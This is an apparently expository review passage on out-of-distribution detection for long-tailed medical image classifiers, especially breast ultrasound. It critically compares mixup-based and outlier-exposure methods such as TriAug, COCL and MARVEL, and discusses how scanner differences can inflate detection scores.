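| Training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
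|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.14 | 88.61 | 96.00 | 86.44 |
| Mixup | 97.01 | 83.17 | 87.53 | 84.02 |
| RegMixup | 97.46 | 89.63 | 96.72 | 90.19 |

Their explanation is that a network trained with mixup is almost never trained on an unmixed image with a definite label, so it learns to spread its probability between classes and does so for nearly every image, whether or not its class is known.

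Lower confidence harms AUROC only when known images lose enough of it to overlap with unseen ones, because AUROC depends only on how the images rank. Suppose the largest softmax probabilities are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 for three known lesions and 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 for three unseen ones. Every known lesion ranks above every unseen one, so AUROC is 100%. After mixup, the values might be 0.85, 0.78 and 0.70 for the known lesions and 0.82, 0.72 and 0.55 for the unseen ones. The known lesion now has the higher value in only six of the nine pairs of one known and one unseen lesion, so AUROC falls to 67%.

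RegMixup adds the ordinary loss on unmixed images back into training:

loss = cross-entropy on the clean image + η × cross-entropy on the mixed image

Pinto and colleagues set η to 1 and found that the exact value made little difference. The clean images teach the network to be confident about real examples, so RegMixup can mix the other images much more heavily than ordinary mixup does. For ordinary mixup, the best α was usually about 0.2, which makes one image contribute at least 90% of the mixture about two-thirds of the time. For RegMixup, the best α was 10 or 20. With α = 10, about 80% of the weights lie between 0.36 and 0.64, so most mixtures show both images clearly. The network learns to be unsure about these heavy mixtures, which Pinto and colleagues suggest imitate OOD images.

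Mixed images imitate unseen lesions imperfectly in ultrasound. An average of two breast images looks like a double exposure, with two overlapping lesion outlines, whereas a neuroendocrine carcinoma looks like an ordinary lesion. RegMixup's gains were also small when the unfamiliar images resembled the known ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC rose only from 81.06% with ordinary training to 81.27% with RegMixup when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10. It rose from 79.68% to 89.32% when they were images of house numbers, which look quite different from those in CIFAR-100.

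### TriAug's three branches

TriAug uses both clean and mixed images, as RegMixup does, but Ye and colleagues divide them among three branches. Each branch has a ResNet50 and a cosine classifier. For two training images x₁ and x₂ and a weight λ drawn with α = 1, the branches receive:

- Plain branch: x₁ alone, after random alterations by a standard method called RandAugment
- Mixed branch: λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂
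- Reverse-mixed branch: (1 − λ)x₁ + λx₂

If x₁ is a fibroadenoma, x₂ is a phyllodes tumour and λ is 0.7, the mixed branch gets an image that is 70% fibroadenoma, and the reverse-mixed branch gets one that is 70% phyllodes tumour. Each lesion's weights in the two branches add up to 1.

All three branches use the balanced sphere loss, written L below. The paper prints the loss for the mixed branch as:

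λL(x₁, y₁) + (1 − λ)L(x₁, y₁)

This must be a misprint, because the two terms are the same apart from their weights, which add up to 1. The formula reduces to the ordinary loss on x₁, with no mixed image and no second label. The loss for the reverse-mixed branch has the same problem. The usual mixup losses, which Ye and colleagues presumably intended, would be:

mixed loss = λL(x_mix, y₁) + (1 − λ)L(x_mix, y₂)

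reverse-mixed loss = (1 − λ)L(x_reverse, y₁) + λL(x_reverse, y₂)

A developer who copied the printed formulas would train all three branches without mixing, so this part of the code is important to check.

Ye and colleagues say that the plain branch stabilises learning, the mixed branch adds variety, and the reverse-mixed branch limits the high entropy that augmentation causes. The last claim is hard to derive from the method. A label of 30% fibroadenoma and 70% phyllodes tumour is as uncertain as one with the percentages reversed. When α is 1, λ and 1 − λ also have the same distribution, so over many random pairs the reverse-mixed branch receives the same kinds of images as the mixed branch. The plain branch is more likely to restore confidence, if any part of the design does.

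The paper also leaves unclear whether the branches share their weights. If they do, adding the three losses gives something close to RegMixup with η = 2, a smaller α and a different basic loss. If they do not, TriAug is an ensemble of three networks, and some of its benefit could come from averaging them. In Pinto and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble of five ordinarily trained networks reached an AUROC of 91.25% on the CIFAR-100 test in the table above, compared with 89.63% for a single RegMixup network.

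TriAug's final step averages the outputs of its three branches. The two mixing branches train on pairs of images, but a clinic has one new image to assess, and the paper does not say how these branches handle it. The simplest option is to send the same unmixed image through all three. The outputs would then be identical if the branches share weights, and averaging them would change nothing. If the weights are separate, the mixing branches would receive a kind of image they had rarely seen in training, because when α is 1, one lesion makes up at least 95% of the mixture only 10% of the time.

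### What TriAug achieved

Ye and colleagues compared TriAug with four other systems and with two variants that used the same augmentation in all three branches. OLTR is an earlier method for recognition with long-tailed data and unseen classes, and PixMix is another augmentation method that blends images. All values are percentages.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
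| Baseline, no augmentation | 27.89 | 36.14 | 31.48 | 72.76 | 59.74 |
| RegMixup | 28.49 | 43.20 | 34.33 | 75.85 | 54.55 |
| OLTR | 42.18 | 30.90 | 35.67 | 59.23 | 73.91 |
| PixMix | 31.71 | 43.51 | 36.69 | 69.68 | 71.28 |
| Three plain branches | 40.77 | 35.35 | 37.87 | 61.09 | 88.85 |
| Three mixup branches | 47.20 | 35.80 | 40.72 | 56.85 | 97.95 |
| TriAug | 47.76 | 37.66 | 42.12 | 78.06 | 61.54 |

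TriAug has the highest F1 and AUROC, but RegMixup and the baseline both have a lower FPR95. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known lesions, RegMixup flags about 336 of the 740 unseen lesions, the baseline 298 and TriAug 285. Three mixup branches flag only 15, fewer than the 37 that random flagging would catch. TriAug can flag fewer unseen lesions than RegMixup here despite its higher AUROC because AUROC covers all thresholds. On these figures, a clinic that could review only 5% of its known lesions would do better with RegMixup.

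RegMixup gives the clearest result for augmentation because Ye and colleagues scored both it and the baseline with softmax. It improved F1, AUROC and FPR95 together. This agrees with what Pinto and colleagues found on photographs. However, the comparison with the baseline does not isolate the effect of mixing if the two systems also differed in other augmentation.

TriAug's lead in F1 is harder to attribute. Its frequency-corrected loss probably explains part of its higher recall. RegMixup normally uses ordinary cross-entropy, and Ye and colleagues do not report giving it the same correction. Three branches without mixing account for 12 of TriAug's 19-point lead in recall. Using mixup in all three branches then raised F1 by about 3 points, and the full TriAug design added another 1.4. The smallest class probably has about eight test cases, so one or two more correct answers there could account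 for most of that last gain.

The F1 values may also not be directly comparable with those in other papers. They equal the harmonic mean of the recall and precision in the table, which are presumably averages over the classes. Many papers instead calculate F1 for each class and then average the results, which often gives a lower value and never a higher one.

### Separating the augmentation from the novelty score

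Ye and colleagues attribute TriAug's detection result to its augmentation. They point out that its AUROC is 21 points higher than that of three mixup branches, and conclude that strong augmentation alone makes the classifier more robust but disrupts the embeddings. The difficulty is that they scored the competing methods with softmax and TriAug with nearest-neighbour distance. The AUROC values that they report for each combination are:

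| Training | Softmax | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.76 | – |
| RegMixup | 75.85 | – |
| TriAug | 56.04 | 78.06 |

With softmax, TriAug does worse than both the baseline and RegMixup. The most useful missing result is RegMixup with nearest-neighbour distance. A gain of just 2.3 points from that score would put RegMixup ahead of TriAug, but RegMixup might equally do worse, since nearest-neighbour distance did worse than softmax on the networks that Anudeep and Sundaresan tested.

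The paper does not state clearly which score it used for the variants with identical branches. If it was nearest-neighbour distance, the 21-point gap supports the claim that combining clean and mixed images produces better embeddings. If it was softmax, the fair comparison is between 56.85% for three mixup branches and 56.04% for TriAug. The plain branch would then have done nothing to restore the difference in confidence between known and unseen lesions, which was TriAug's purpose.

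Mixup cannot be the only reason the variants were poor at detection, because three plain branches were too. The loss, the cosine classifiers and the random alterations could all have contributed. For example, an alteration that changes contrast or blurs an edge may teach the network to ignore a feature that distinguishes an unseen tumour.

These results bear on the disagreement between Vaze and Wei. For the five systems that Ye and colleagues definitely scored with softmax (the baseline, RegMixup, OLTR, PixMix and TriAug), the correlation between F1 and AUROC is −0.76. Systems that classified better tended to detect worse, although RegMixup improved both. The choice of detection score matters here too, because changing it moves TriAug from the worst detector of the five to the best without changing its F1.

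TriAug's AUROC is 2.2 points higher than RegMixup's, but the difference could be due to random variation. With about 781 known and 740 unseen cases, a common approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points for the difference, if the two systems' errors are independent. Testing both systems on the same cases would usually narrow the margin, while differences between training runs would widen it. Ye and colleagues report one value for each system, with no repeat runs or standard deviations. All the values come from one private dataset, in which cysts probably make up most of the unseen cases.

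A developer could measure the effect of the augmentation by training four networks, one each with ordinary images, mixup, RegMixup and TriAug, and giving them all the same frequency-corrected loss and number of branches. Scoring each network with both softmax and nearest-neighbour distance would fill the gaps in the table above. Repeating the training at least five times with different random seeds would show how much the results vary.

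### Mixing the rarer classes on purpose

Random pairs usually include a common lesion, but a developer can also choose which classes to mix. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Long-tailed and Fine-grained Skin Lesion Images* (2022), Mehta and colleagues apply mixup among the middle and tail classes to address the shortage of rare examples. Because different skin lesions can look very similar, they also use prototype learning, which represents each class by one or more typical embeddings and compares new images with them. According to the paper, the combination improves the detection of unknown conditions while maintaining accuracy on the known ones.

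The approach suits the problem better than random mixup in one respect: if the mixed images are added to the training set, the rarer classes also get more label weight. A class with 28 training images can form 378 pairs within the class and many more with other classes, but its contribution still comes from the same 28 images.

Mixing could also make false flags worse. If rare lesions appear in training mostly in mixtures with soft labels, the network may become less confident about the classes it already tends to flag as unseen. Prototypes might counteract this by pulling the examples of each class closer together. Counting the false flags in each known class, with and without mixing, would show which effect is stronger.

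Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) discuss this skin study but do not include its method in their comparison. They criticise it for treating OOD detection only as the recognition of new classes, which leaves out changes in equipment and image type. This omission limits the method's use as a general safety check, but new classes are what a system for unseen breast lesions has to detect.

Augmentation can also help the tail classes by keeping the rare lesion intact and changing its background. *Saliency-guided and Patch-based Mixup for Long-tailed Skin Cancer Image Classification* (2024) combines lesions from tail classes with backgrounds from head classes, using a saliency map, which marks the most informative parts of an image, to help preserve the lesion. Wei and colleagues similarly paste tail images onto other backgrounds, including images from outside the known classes. On long-tailed CIFAR-100,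 adding this step raised accuracy from 43.93% to 46.23% and the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from images of house numbers from 79.52% to 83.11%.

Changing the background is riskier in ultrasound than in photographs of skin or everyday objects because the area beneath a breast lesion often helps with diagnosis. A fluid-filled cyst tends to make this area brighter, while many cancers cast a dark shadow. Pasting a carcinoma over the bright area beneath a cyst would create a misleading image for both classification and detection. Moving the lesion together with the tissue beneath it would be safer, and a radiologist could check a sample of the resulting images before training.

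## Training with outlier images

TriAug uses only training images of known diagnoses. Outlier exposure adds images that belong to no known class, so that the network learns to reject them. For example, a developer could add everyday photographs or thyroid scans to a training set of breast lesions. Developers hope that a network trained to have low confidence on these images will also have low confidence on lesion types it has never seen.

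### The loss for outlier images

Outlier exposure keeps the ordinary loss for known images and adds a second term for the outliers:

loss = cross-entropy on known images + λ × outlier loss

outlier loss = −(1/8) [log p(1) + … + log p(8)]

With eight known classes, the outlier loss is lowest, at 2.08, when every class has a probability of 1/8. If the network assigns a thyroid scan a probability of 93% for fibroadenoma and 1% for each of the other seven classes, the loss is 4.04. Training then lowers the fibroadenoma logit and raises the other seven. The weight λ controls how much the outliers count in training. After training, the system can use the softmax novelty score.

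Outlier exposure works well on everyday photographs. Wang and colleagues found that it reached an AUROC of 96.68% on balanced CIFAR10 and 89.92% on the long-tailed version, about 11 and 18 points above ordinary training. Its AUROC was still almost 7 points lower on the long-tailed data.

### How uniform targets suppress rare classes

A network gives similar predictions to images it cannot tell apart. Suppose that n training images of one known class and m outliers have nearly the same embedding. The loss is then lowest when the network gives that class a probability of:

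p = (n + λm/8) / (n + λm)

With λ = 0.5, 100 outliers lower the best probability to 97% for a head class with 1,343 training images and to only 44% for a tail class with 28. Ordinary lesions from the tail class therefore get a novelty score of 0.56. This calculation assumes the worst case, in which the embeddings of a class and the outliers overlap completely, but tail classes are the ones that tend to overlap with outliers.

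Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, add that a uniform target does not suit a network trained on long-tailed data. Such a network favours common classes when the evidence is weak, while the outlier loss pushes it towards equal probabilities. They warn that using class frequencies as the target instead can strengthen the bias towards common classes. In their comparison, however, a method with a long-tailed target reached an AUROC of 92.08% on long-tailed CIFAR10, compared with 89.76% for the uniform target.

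The problem also seems to occur in medical images. Anudeep and Sundaresan report that models trained with outlier exposure had almost 0% accuracy on the rarest retinal classes. The outliers may not be the cause, since ordinary training on long-tailed data can also produce this result.

### Keeping rare classes apart from outliers

One way to handle rare diseases is hierarchical outlier detection, which Roy and colleagues (2022) used for skin conditions. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method treats the common conditions as known classes and all the rare ones as outliers. The training outliers are therefore real diseases, photographed in the same way as the known ones. Wei and colleagues point out that the method needs disease labels for these outliers. The drawback is that the network cannot name any of the rare conditions.

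PASCL, the method of Wang and colleagues, treats rare classes as known. It adds a contrastive loss that pulls together the embeddings of images from the same tail class and pushes them away from those of outliers and other tail classes. The loss excludes head classes because they and the outliers make up most of the training data, so including them would mostly train the network to separate head classes from outliers, which it already does fairly well.

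PASCL also addresses a side effect of training on two kinds of image. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using their average and spread in the training data. If half of the training images are photographs, these statistics will not match those from a clinic where every image is an ultrasound scan. PASCL therefore uses separate normalisation and classification layers for detecting outliers and for labelling known images. On long-tailed CIFAR10, it improved on outlier exposure by 1 point in AUROC and nearly 4 points in accuracy.

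### Giving outliers a class of their own

COCL, the method of Miao and colleagues, replaces the uniform target with an extra class for outliers. For breast lesions, the network would have nine logits instead of eight, and the probability of the ninth class would be the novelty score.

On long-tailed CIFAR10, the outlier class alone hardly changed AUROC, which was 89.91% compared with 89.76% for outlier exposure with uniform targets. Adding logit adjustment, which corrects for class frequency, raised AUROC to 91.56% with the outlier class but slightly lowered it with uniform targets.

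COCL adds three steps:

- Each tail class has a learned prototype. Training pulls tail images towards their prototype and pushes them away from outliers.
- A second loss gathers the outliers together and keeps them at a distance from head classes, so that fewer outliers pass as common classes.
- At test time, the system applies post-hoc logit adjustment to the known classes and leaves the outlier logit unchanged.

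The correction in the last step can change whether the system flags an image. Suppose an image has logits of 1 for TriAug's smallest class, 0 for its largest and 3 for the outlier class, and the other six classes are negligible. The outlier probability is 84%, so the system would probably flag the image. With τ = 1, the correction adds 4.58 to the smallest class's logit and 0.71 to the largest's, and the outlier probability falls to 7%. This is correct for a rare known lesion, but the system would now also treat an unseen lesion with the same logits as known.

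Miao and colleagues report detection separately for tail and head classes. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar photographs.

| Method | CIFAR10, tail | CIFAR10, head | CIFAR100, tail | CIFAR100, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 82.60 | 95.97 | 64.08 | 84.42 |
| Outlier class only | 84.84 | 95.79 | 66.11 | 83.85 |
| COCL | 91.91 | 96.34 | 74.85 | 87.73 |

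Most of the gain is in the tail classes, as intended. However, these averages include test sets that look very different from the known images. When the network was trained on long-tailed CIFAR100 and tested against the similar photographs of CIFAR10, COCL had an AUROC of 62.05%, slightly below outlier exposure's 62.60%.

Wei and colleagues argue that a single class is a poor fit for a varied collection of outliers. Their method, EAT, uses several abstention classes, 3 for CIFAR10 and 30 for CIFAR100. The outliers have no preset labels. At each training step, the program assigns each outlier to the abstention class with the highest logit, then trains the network to predict that class. The novelty score is the sum of the abstention probabilities. EAT's other main step is to paste tail images onto outlier backgrounds, which discourages the network from using the background to decide whether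 an image is known.

Without its abstention classes, EAT's AUROC for detecting house numbers fell from 97.92% to 84.91% with the CIFAR10 network. Like COCL, EAT was weaker when the unfamiliar photographs resembled the known ones. With CIFAR100 as the known data and CIFAR10 as the unfamiliar data, its AUPR was 55.30%, compared with 57.57% for outlier exposure.

The FPR95 values for PASCL and EAT are not comparable with those for COCL and MARVEL, because PASCL and EAT treat unfamiliar images as positive. On long-tailed CIFAR10, outlier exposure has an FPR95 of about 35% when unfamiliar images are positive and 53% when known images are positive.

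### Making room for the tail without shrinking the head

Protecting the tail can harm the common classes. He, Peng and colleagues, in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared accuracy on a long-tailed version of ImageNet.

| Training | Head accuracy (%) | Tail accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 67.5 | 13.7 |
| PASCL | 54.73 | 36.26 |
| EAT | 59.46 | 34.12 |
| PATT, their own method | 69.72 | 34.19 |

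PATT describes each known class as a cloud of embeddings on a sphere, with a central direction and a concentration that sets how tightly the cloud gathers around it. It uses a formula for the average loss over infinitely many extra training examples from each cloud, so it does not have to draw any. This in effect gives a tail class more varied examples, but the estimate of the cloud still depends on the few real images in the class.

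After training, PATT multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight between 0 and 2. It gives high weights to numbers that help identify tail classes and low weights to those that make outliers look like known classes. The novelty score is an energy score computed from the reweighted embedding.

All of these results come from photographs, and the ranking changed considerably in medical images. Of the four earlier long-tailed methods that Anudeep and Sundaresan tested on images of skin and bowel tissue, PATT was the newest and had the lowest average AUROC.

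### How MARVEL works

MARVEL, published in July 2026, combines several of these ideas and tests them on medical images. Its encoder, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, passes its embedding to four small classifiers called experts. Half of each training batch is medical images from known classes, and the other half is photographs from 100 ImageNet categories.

Three of the experts assign an image to one of the known classes or to an outlier class. They differ in the strength τ of their logit adjustment. With 50 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest, a rare image must beat the most common class by τ log 50:

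| Expert | τ | Margin, rarest class against most common |
|---|---|---|
| Head-biased | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 1 | 3.9 |
| Tail-biased | 2 | 7.8 |

The fourth expert makes only a binary decision between known and outlier. To name a known lesion, the system ignores the outlier class and averages the class probabilities from the first three experts. The novelty score uses all four:

novelty = ½ × (average outlier-class probability from the three experts + outlier probability from the fourth)

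If the three experts give the outlier class probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40%, and the fourth gives 90%, the score is ½ × (0.30 + 0.90) = 0.60.

The three class experts also compute their logits in an unusual way. Like PATT, MARVEL represents each class by a direction μ_c and a concentration κ_c. For an embedding u of length 1, the logit is:

z_c = A(κ_c μ_c + u) − A(κ_c μ_c)

A(v) is the logarithm of the average of exp(vᵀw) over all directions w. For example, with an embedding of three numbers, if u points along the class direction, the logit is 0.90 for a tight class (κ = 10) and 0.43 for a loose one (κ = 1). If u is at right angles to the class direction, the logits are 0.04 and 0.15. The logit of a loose class therefore falls less as an image moves away from the class centre, so the boundary between a tight class and a loose one can curve. When κ is very large for every class, the logits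 approach those of a cosine classifier, the type used in TriAug.

The MARVEL paper prints one version of this formula with the opposite sign, which would give the best-matching class the lowest logit. The printed logits also lie between −1 and 1, a range too narrow to overcome a margin of 3.9, so the code presumably multiplies them by a constant. Both details are worth checking against the code before rebuilding MARVEL from the paper.

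Anudeep and Sundaresan trained every network with seven random seeds and averaged the results. Without the fourth expert, overall AUROC fell from 88.70% to 79.63% on retinal images and by about 11 points on each of the other two datasets. Increasing the number of experts from one to three raised AUROC, but adding another lowered it. The paper reports only overall AUROC for these tests, so it is unclear which parts of the design help with unseen diseases.

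### Photographs are easy and unseen diseases are hard

MARVEL has the best average AUROC on all three datasets, but unseen classes are only one of the five kinds of input in that average. The table shows the average and the result on unseen classes alone, both as percentages.

| Method | Retina, average | Retina, unseen | Skin, average | Skin, unseen | Bowel, average | Bowel, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
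| Outlier exposure | 70.77 | 53.60 | 67.87 | 44.81 | 72.44 | 61.02 |
| PASCL | 79.09 | 54.83 | 80.94 | 44.69 | 81.60 | 53.58 |
| EAT | 72.19 | 58.67 | 79.32 | 47.81 | 83.10 | 62.49 |
| PATT | 75.61 | 50.05 | 66.09 | 53.35 | 71.19 | 55.81 |
| COCL | 87.38 | 53.23 | 82.31 | 49.18 | 82.19 | 52.39 |
| MARVEL | 91.09 | 59.85 | 87.23 | 54.04 | 90.49 | 69.18 |

An average over all five kinds of input can hide poor detection of unseen classes. A detector that scored only 50% on unseen classes would still average 90% if it were perfect on the other four. Its average FPR95 would be 19%, slightly better than MARVEL's 21.11% on retinal images. COCL's average on retinal images was almost 17 points higher than outlier exposure's, but COCL was slightly worse at detecting unseen diseases.

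On everyday photographs, MARVEL's AUROC was 100% for the retinal and skin networks and 99.86% for the bowel tissue network. These scores are unsurprising because the training outliers were also everyday photographs, though from a different collection. The networks could reject the test photographs by the same features, such as colours and objects that never appear in a medical image.

The FPR95 values show how few unseen images MARVEL would flag in use. Random flagging would catch about 5% of them.

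| Unseen classes | Images | FPR95 (%) | Flagged by MARVEL | Expected from random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 113 | 91.15 | 10 | 6 |
| Skin | 3,822 | 94.68 | 203 | 191 |
| Bowel tissue | 9,252 | 83.93 | 1,487 | 463 |

The retinal result is imprecise because the 113 images cover 24 conditions, fewer than five each on average. A common approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 points for the AUROC. The standard deviation over the seven seeds is only 0.51 points, but it reflects differences between training runs evaluated on the same test images. EAT's AUROC was about 1 point lower, and its FPR95 was identical.

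The skin result is hard to interpret because melanoma is listed as both a training class and an unseen class. The paper describes eight skin categories, but its class table names only seven, so one of the melanoma entries is probably a misprint for squamous cell carcinoma, the dataset's remaining category. If melanoma really was in both groups, the detector's score fell when it recognised a disease it had been trained on. If half of the unseen images were melanomas with an AUROC of 50%, the other half would have an AUROC of 58%, which is still poor. The skin result is weak evidence about unseen diseases until someone checks the public code, which should show which classes the experiment used.

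The best result is on bowel tissue, but the unseen classes there are slide background, debris and normal bowel lining, none of which is a disease. Empty background may also be much easier to detect than the other two classes. If the three classes were equally large and the detector were perfect on background, it would average only 54% on the other two.

Anudeep and Sundaresan acknowledge that unseen classes were the hardest test, and describe them as the only one in which AUROC fell below 85%. They add that the method may depend on how diverse and representative the training outliers are. The figures between 54% and 69% are the relevant ones for a breast clinic, because an unseen tumour comes from the same body part as the known ones, and often from the same machine.

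### Choosing outliers for breast ultrasound

Training outliers should ideally resemble the unseen lesions that will appear in the clinic, but nobody knows in advance what those look like. Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation*, found that six sets of unfamiliar photographs produced clearly different energy values in the same network. Outliers from one set may therefore represent another set poorly. Their method, AdaptOD, corrects for this while the network is in use. It keeps a running average of how strongly each known class is activated by images flagged as unfamiliar, then gives less weight to the classes that such images often activate.

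This kind of adaptation would be risky in a clinic. If the system mistakes rare known lesions for unseen ones, the rare lesions enter the running average and change later patients' scores. The same image could also get different scores on different days. Choosing better outliers for training avoids both problems.

Everyday photographs are free and plentiful, but the network mainly learns from them what an ultrasound image looks like. This would help it reject a file uploaded by mistake, though checking the file header, which usually records the type of examination, may be enough for that. MARVEL's results give little reason to expect that photographs would also help the network detect unseen lesion types, and they take up half of the training batch.

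Ultrasound images of other organs are harder to tell from breast scans because they share the same grey-scale speckle. However, the network may learn to recognise the surrounding anatomy instead of the lesion. A thyroid scan shows the windpipe and large blood vessels, but learning to recognise these would not help detect an unseen type of breast tumour, which is surrounded by ordinary breast tissue. Cropping every image closely around the lesion would remove this clue, but some thyroid nodules might then look so much like a known type of breast lesion that training on them as outliers would lower the network's confidence in that type. If the thyroid and breast scans came from different machines, the network could also learn to recognise the machine.

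Rare breast lesions are the closest match to what the detector has to find, and using them as training outliers follows the approach of Roy and colleagues. The network can learn from them which features distinguish a new type of lesion from the known ones in the same tissue. The developer must keep other diagnoses for the test. In BUS-CoT, for example, the developer could use mucinous carcinoma and radial scar as training outliers (120 lesions) and hold out atypical ductal hyperplasia and Paget disease for the test (119 lesions), then swap the two groups and repeat the experiment.

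The network may memorise the outliers because there are only 120 of them. If about 1,565 of the 2,236 known lesions were used for training and outliers filled half of each batch, the network would see each outlier about 13 times as often as each known lesion. Using a smaller share of outliers in each batch would reduce this risk. The network could also learn to flag the image style of published case reports, which probably supplied many of the rare lesions.

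The thousands of BUS-CoT lesions labelled only "other malignant" are unsafe to use as outlier images because they may include ordinary ductal carcinomas. Training the network to reject those would teach it to flag the most common breast cancer as an unseen type.

A developer could also create artificial outliers, for example by using a diffusion model to blend the features of two known subtypes into an unfamiliar lesion within realistic tissue. But the network might learn to detect traces left by the generator instead of the unfamiliar lesion. If the training data also included synthetic images of known lesions, those traces would no longer distinguish the outliers. A blended lesion may also look like a real but unusual member of a known class.

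Some methods create outliers directly as embeddings. He and colleagues describe several that sample from regions where known images are unlikely to fall. This avoids the visible traces that an image generator can leave, but for a class with 28 training images it is hard to tell which regions are empty. Some of the artificial outliers may fall where an unusual phyllodes tumour would, and the network would then learn to reject such tumours.

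None of the experiments described here used any of these outliers to train an ultrasound network. The argument for rare subtypes therefore relies on their similarity to the target, while the evidence against photographs comes from results on retina, skin and bowel tissue. A developer could compare the outlier types by training the same network without outliers and then with each type in turn, using the same loss function and number of outliers for each type.

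## Telling disease from scanner: evidence from fetal ultrasound

A detector can reach a high AUROC just because the unseen lesions in its test set come from different machines than the known lesions. The most direct evidence on this problem comes from fetal ultrasound, where researchers have compared images from several hospitals and machines.

### How equipment and operators change the image

The probe sets the frequency of the sound. High frequencies show finer detail but fade sooner in tissue, so deep structures look darker and less distinct. Gain is the amplification the scanner applies to returning echoes. Raising the gain brightens the whole image, including the noise, so a cyst, which should be black, can fill with grey and look solid. If the gain is too low, a solid hypoechoic tumour can look like a cyst.

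Speckle is the grainy texture of an ultrasound image, caused by echoes from structures too small to see individually, which reinforce each other at some points and cancel out at others. The grain depends on the probe and depth as well as the tissue, and manufacturers use different software to smooth it. Many scanners also combine views from several angles, which reduces speckle but weakens the diagnostic shadows and bright areas beneath lesions.

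Colour Doppler shows blood flow by laying coloured patches over the grey-scale image, which hides some of the texture underneath. The operator chooses the angle, depth and pressure of the probe, decides which frame to save, and may add measurement marks. A doctor who suspects something unusual may switch on Doppler or take extra measurements, so the coloured patches and measurement marks can become associated with rare diagnoses.

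### How a scanner can pass for a disease

Suppose 80% of the known lesions in a test set come from machine A and 20% from machine B, while 80% of the unseen lesions come from B and 20% from A. A detector that recognises only the machine gives every image from B a score of 1 and every image from A a score of 0. In a random pair of one unseen and one known lesion, the unseen one scores higher 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and the two tie 32% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 80%. This is slightly higher than TriAug's 78.06%, although the detector uses no information about the lesion.

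Such an imbalance can easily arise by accident. A hospital may need ten or fifteen years to collect a few cases of a rare tumour, and some of them will have been scanned on machines it no longer uses. Ye and colleagues did not study domain shift, and they name no scanner in their description of the TriAug dataset. Nothing suggests that their known and unseen lesions were scanned on different machines, but their results do not rule it out.

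Using the same scanner model for normal and abnormal cases avoids confusing scanner differences with disease. *Learning normal appearance for fetal anomaly screening* (Chotzoglou, Day and colleagues, 2020) compared normal fetal hearts with malformed ones from the same clinic, using only images from the Aplio i800.

### Which network should supply the novelty score?

A system usually takes its novelty score from the network that makes the diagnosis. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, tested whether a network trained for a different task would give a better score. Their main task was to recognise the anatomical plane, the part of the fetus shown in the image. They trained other networks on the same 8,963 images to predict information stored in the file header.

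| Task | Classes and number of images |
|---|---|
| Anatomical plane | Abdomen 1,947; brain 3,059; femur 1,832; thorax 2,125 |
| Scanner | GE Voluson S 3,723; V830 2,282; E10 2,958 |
| Image type | Single grey-scale region 6,786; several regions 1,964; colour Doppler 213 |
| Mother's body mass index | Underweight 2,452; normal 2,260; overweight 2,230; obese 2,021 |

They combined each task with eight ways of measuring uncertainty:

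- Softmax entropy, with and without temperature scaling
- An extra output that predicts either the loss or the chance of a wrong answer
- Two methods, DUQ and DDU, that estimate how densely the training embeddings lie around the new image
- Repeated predictions, either with random parts of the network switched off (MC-dropout) or from several output layers with different starting weights (a lightweight ensemble)

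The first two lines each cover two methods. Five random seeds for each combination gave 8 × 4 × 5 = 160 models, all based on ResNet-50.

The training images came from a private collection called SONAI. Wong and colleagues first checked how well the plane networks labelled images of the same four planes from elsewhere. Accuracy fell on BCNatal, which came from another site with similarly advanced scanners, and fell further on African images from less advanced scanners. They then measured how well each network separated the SONAI test images from four unfamiliar sets.

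| Unfamiliar set | What differs from the training images | Task with the best detection |
|---|---|---|
| BCNatal | Site and image characteristics | Scanner |
| African | Site, scanner and image quality | Scanner |
| SONAI (Other) | Anatomy | Plane, by far |
| BCNatal (Other) | Anatomy, site and, for some images, probe or protocol | Scanner, slightly ahead of plane |

The scanner networks performed best on the first two sets with almost every uncertainty method. Wong and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise scanners makes a network sensitive to texture and noise, while learning to recognise planes makes it sensitive to anatomy. The African images were easier to detect than the BCNatal ones, as expected given their lower quality.

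Scanner differences can inflate scores on a test of new anatomy. The images in BCNatal (Other) show unfamiliar planes, but Wong and colleagues believe the scanner networks did well on them because some came from different probes or protocols. SONAI (Other) is the better test of whether a network detects new anatomy because its images come from the original collection, and the plane networks had a clear lead on it.

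For a breast system, these results support taking the disease score from a network trained on lesions and using a separate score to monitor image quality. But the anatomical differences in this study were much larger than those between lesion subtypes, so a network that detects an unfamiliar plane of the fetus may still miss a neuroendocrine carcinoma among other breast cancers. All three training scanners came from one manufacturer, and a network trained on scanners from more manufacturers might behave differently.

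### Why the best detector was not the best at abstaining

Wong and colleagues then used the same uncertainty scores to decide when the plane classifier should abstain. They varied the threshold, measured accuracy on the images that the classifier still labelled, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. On both BCNatal and the African images, the plane networks' uncertainty generally gave better results than the scanner networks', even though the scanner networks were better at detecting these images as unfamiliar.

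A made-up example shows how this can happen. A classifier mislabels 5 of 50 images from a familiar scanner and 10 of 50 from a new one, and a clinic can review half of the 100 images. Score S separates the two scanners perfectly, so it flags all 50 images from the new scanner, which include 10 of the 15 errors. Score E is better at identifying likely errors, and the 50 images it flags include 12 of them.

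| Score | Flagged, familiar scanner | Flagged, new scanner | AUROC for the new scanner | Accuracy on unflagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 50 | 100% | 45/50 = 90% |
| E | 20 | 30 | 60% | 47/50 = 94% |

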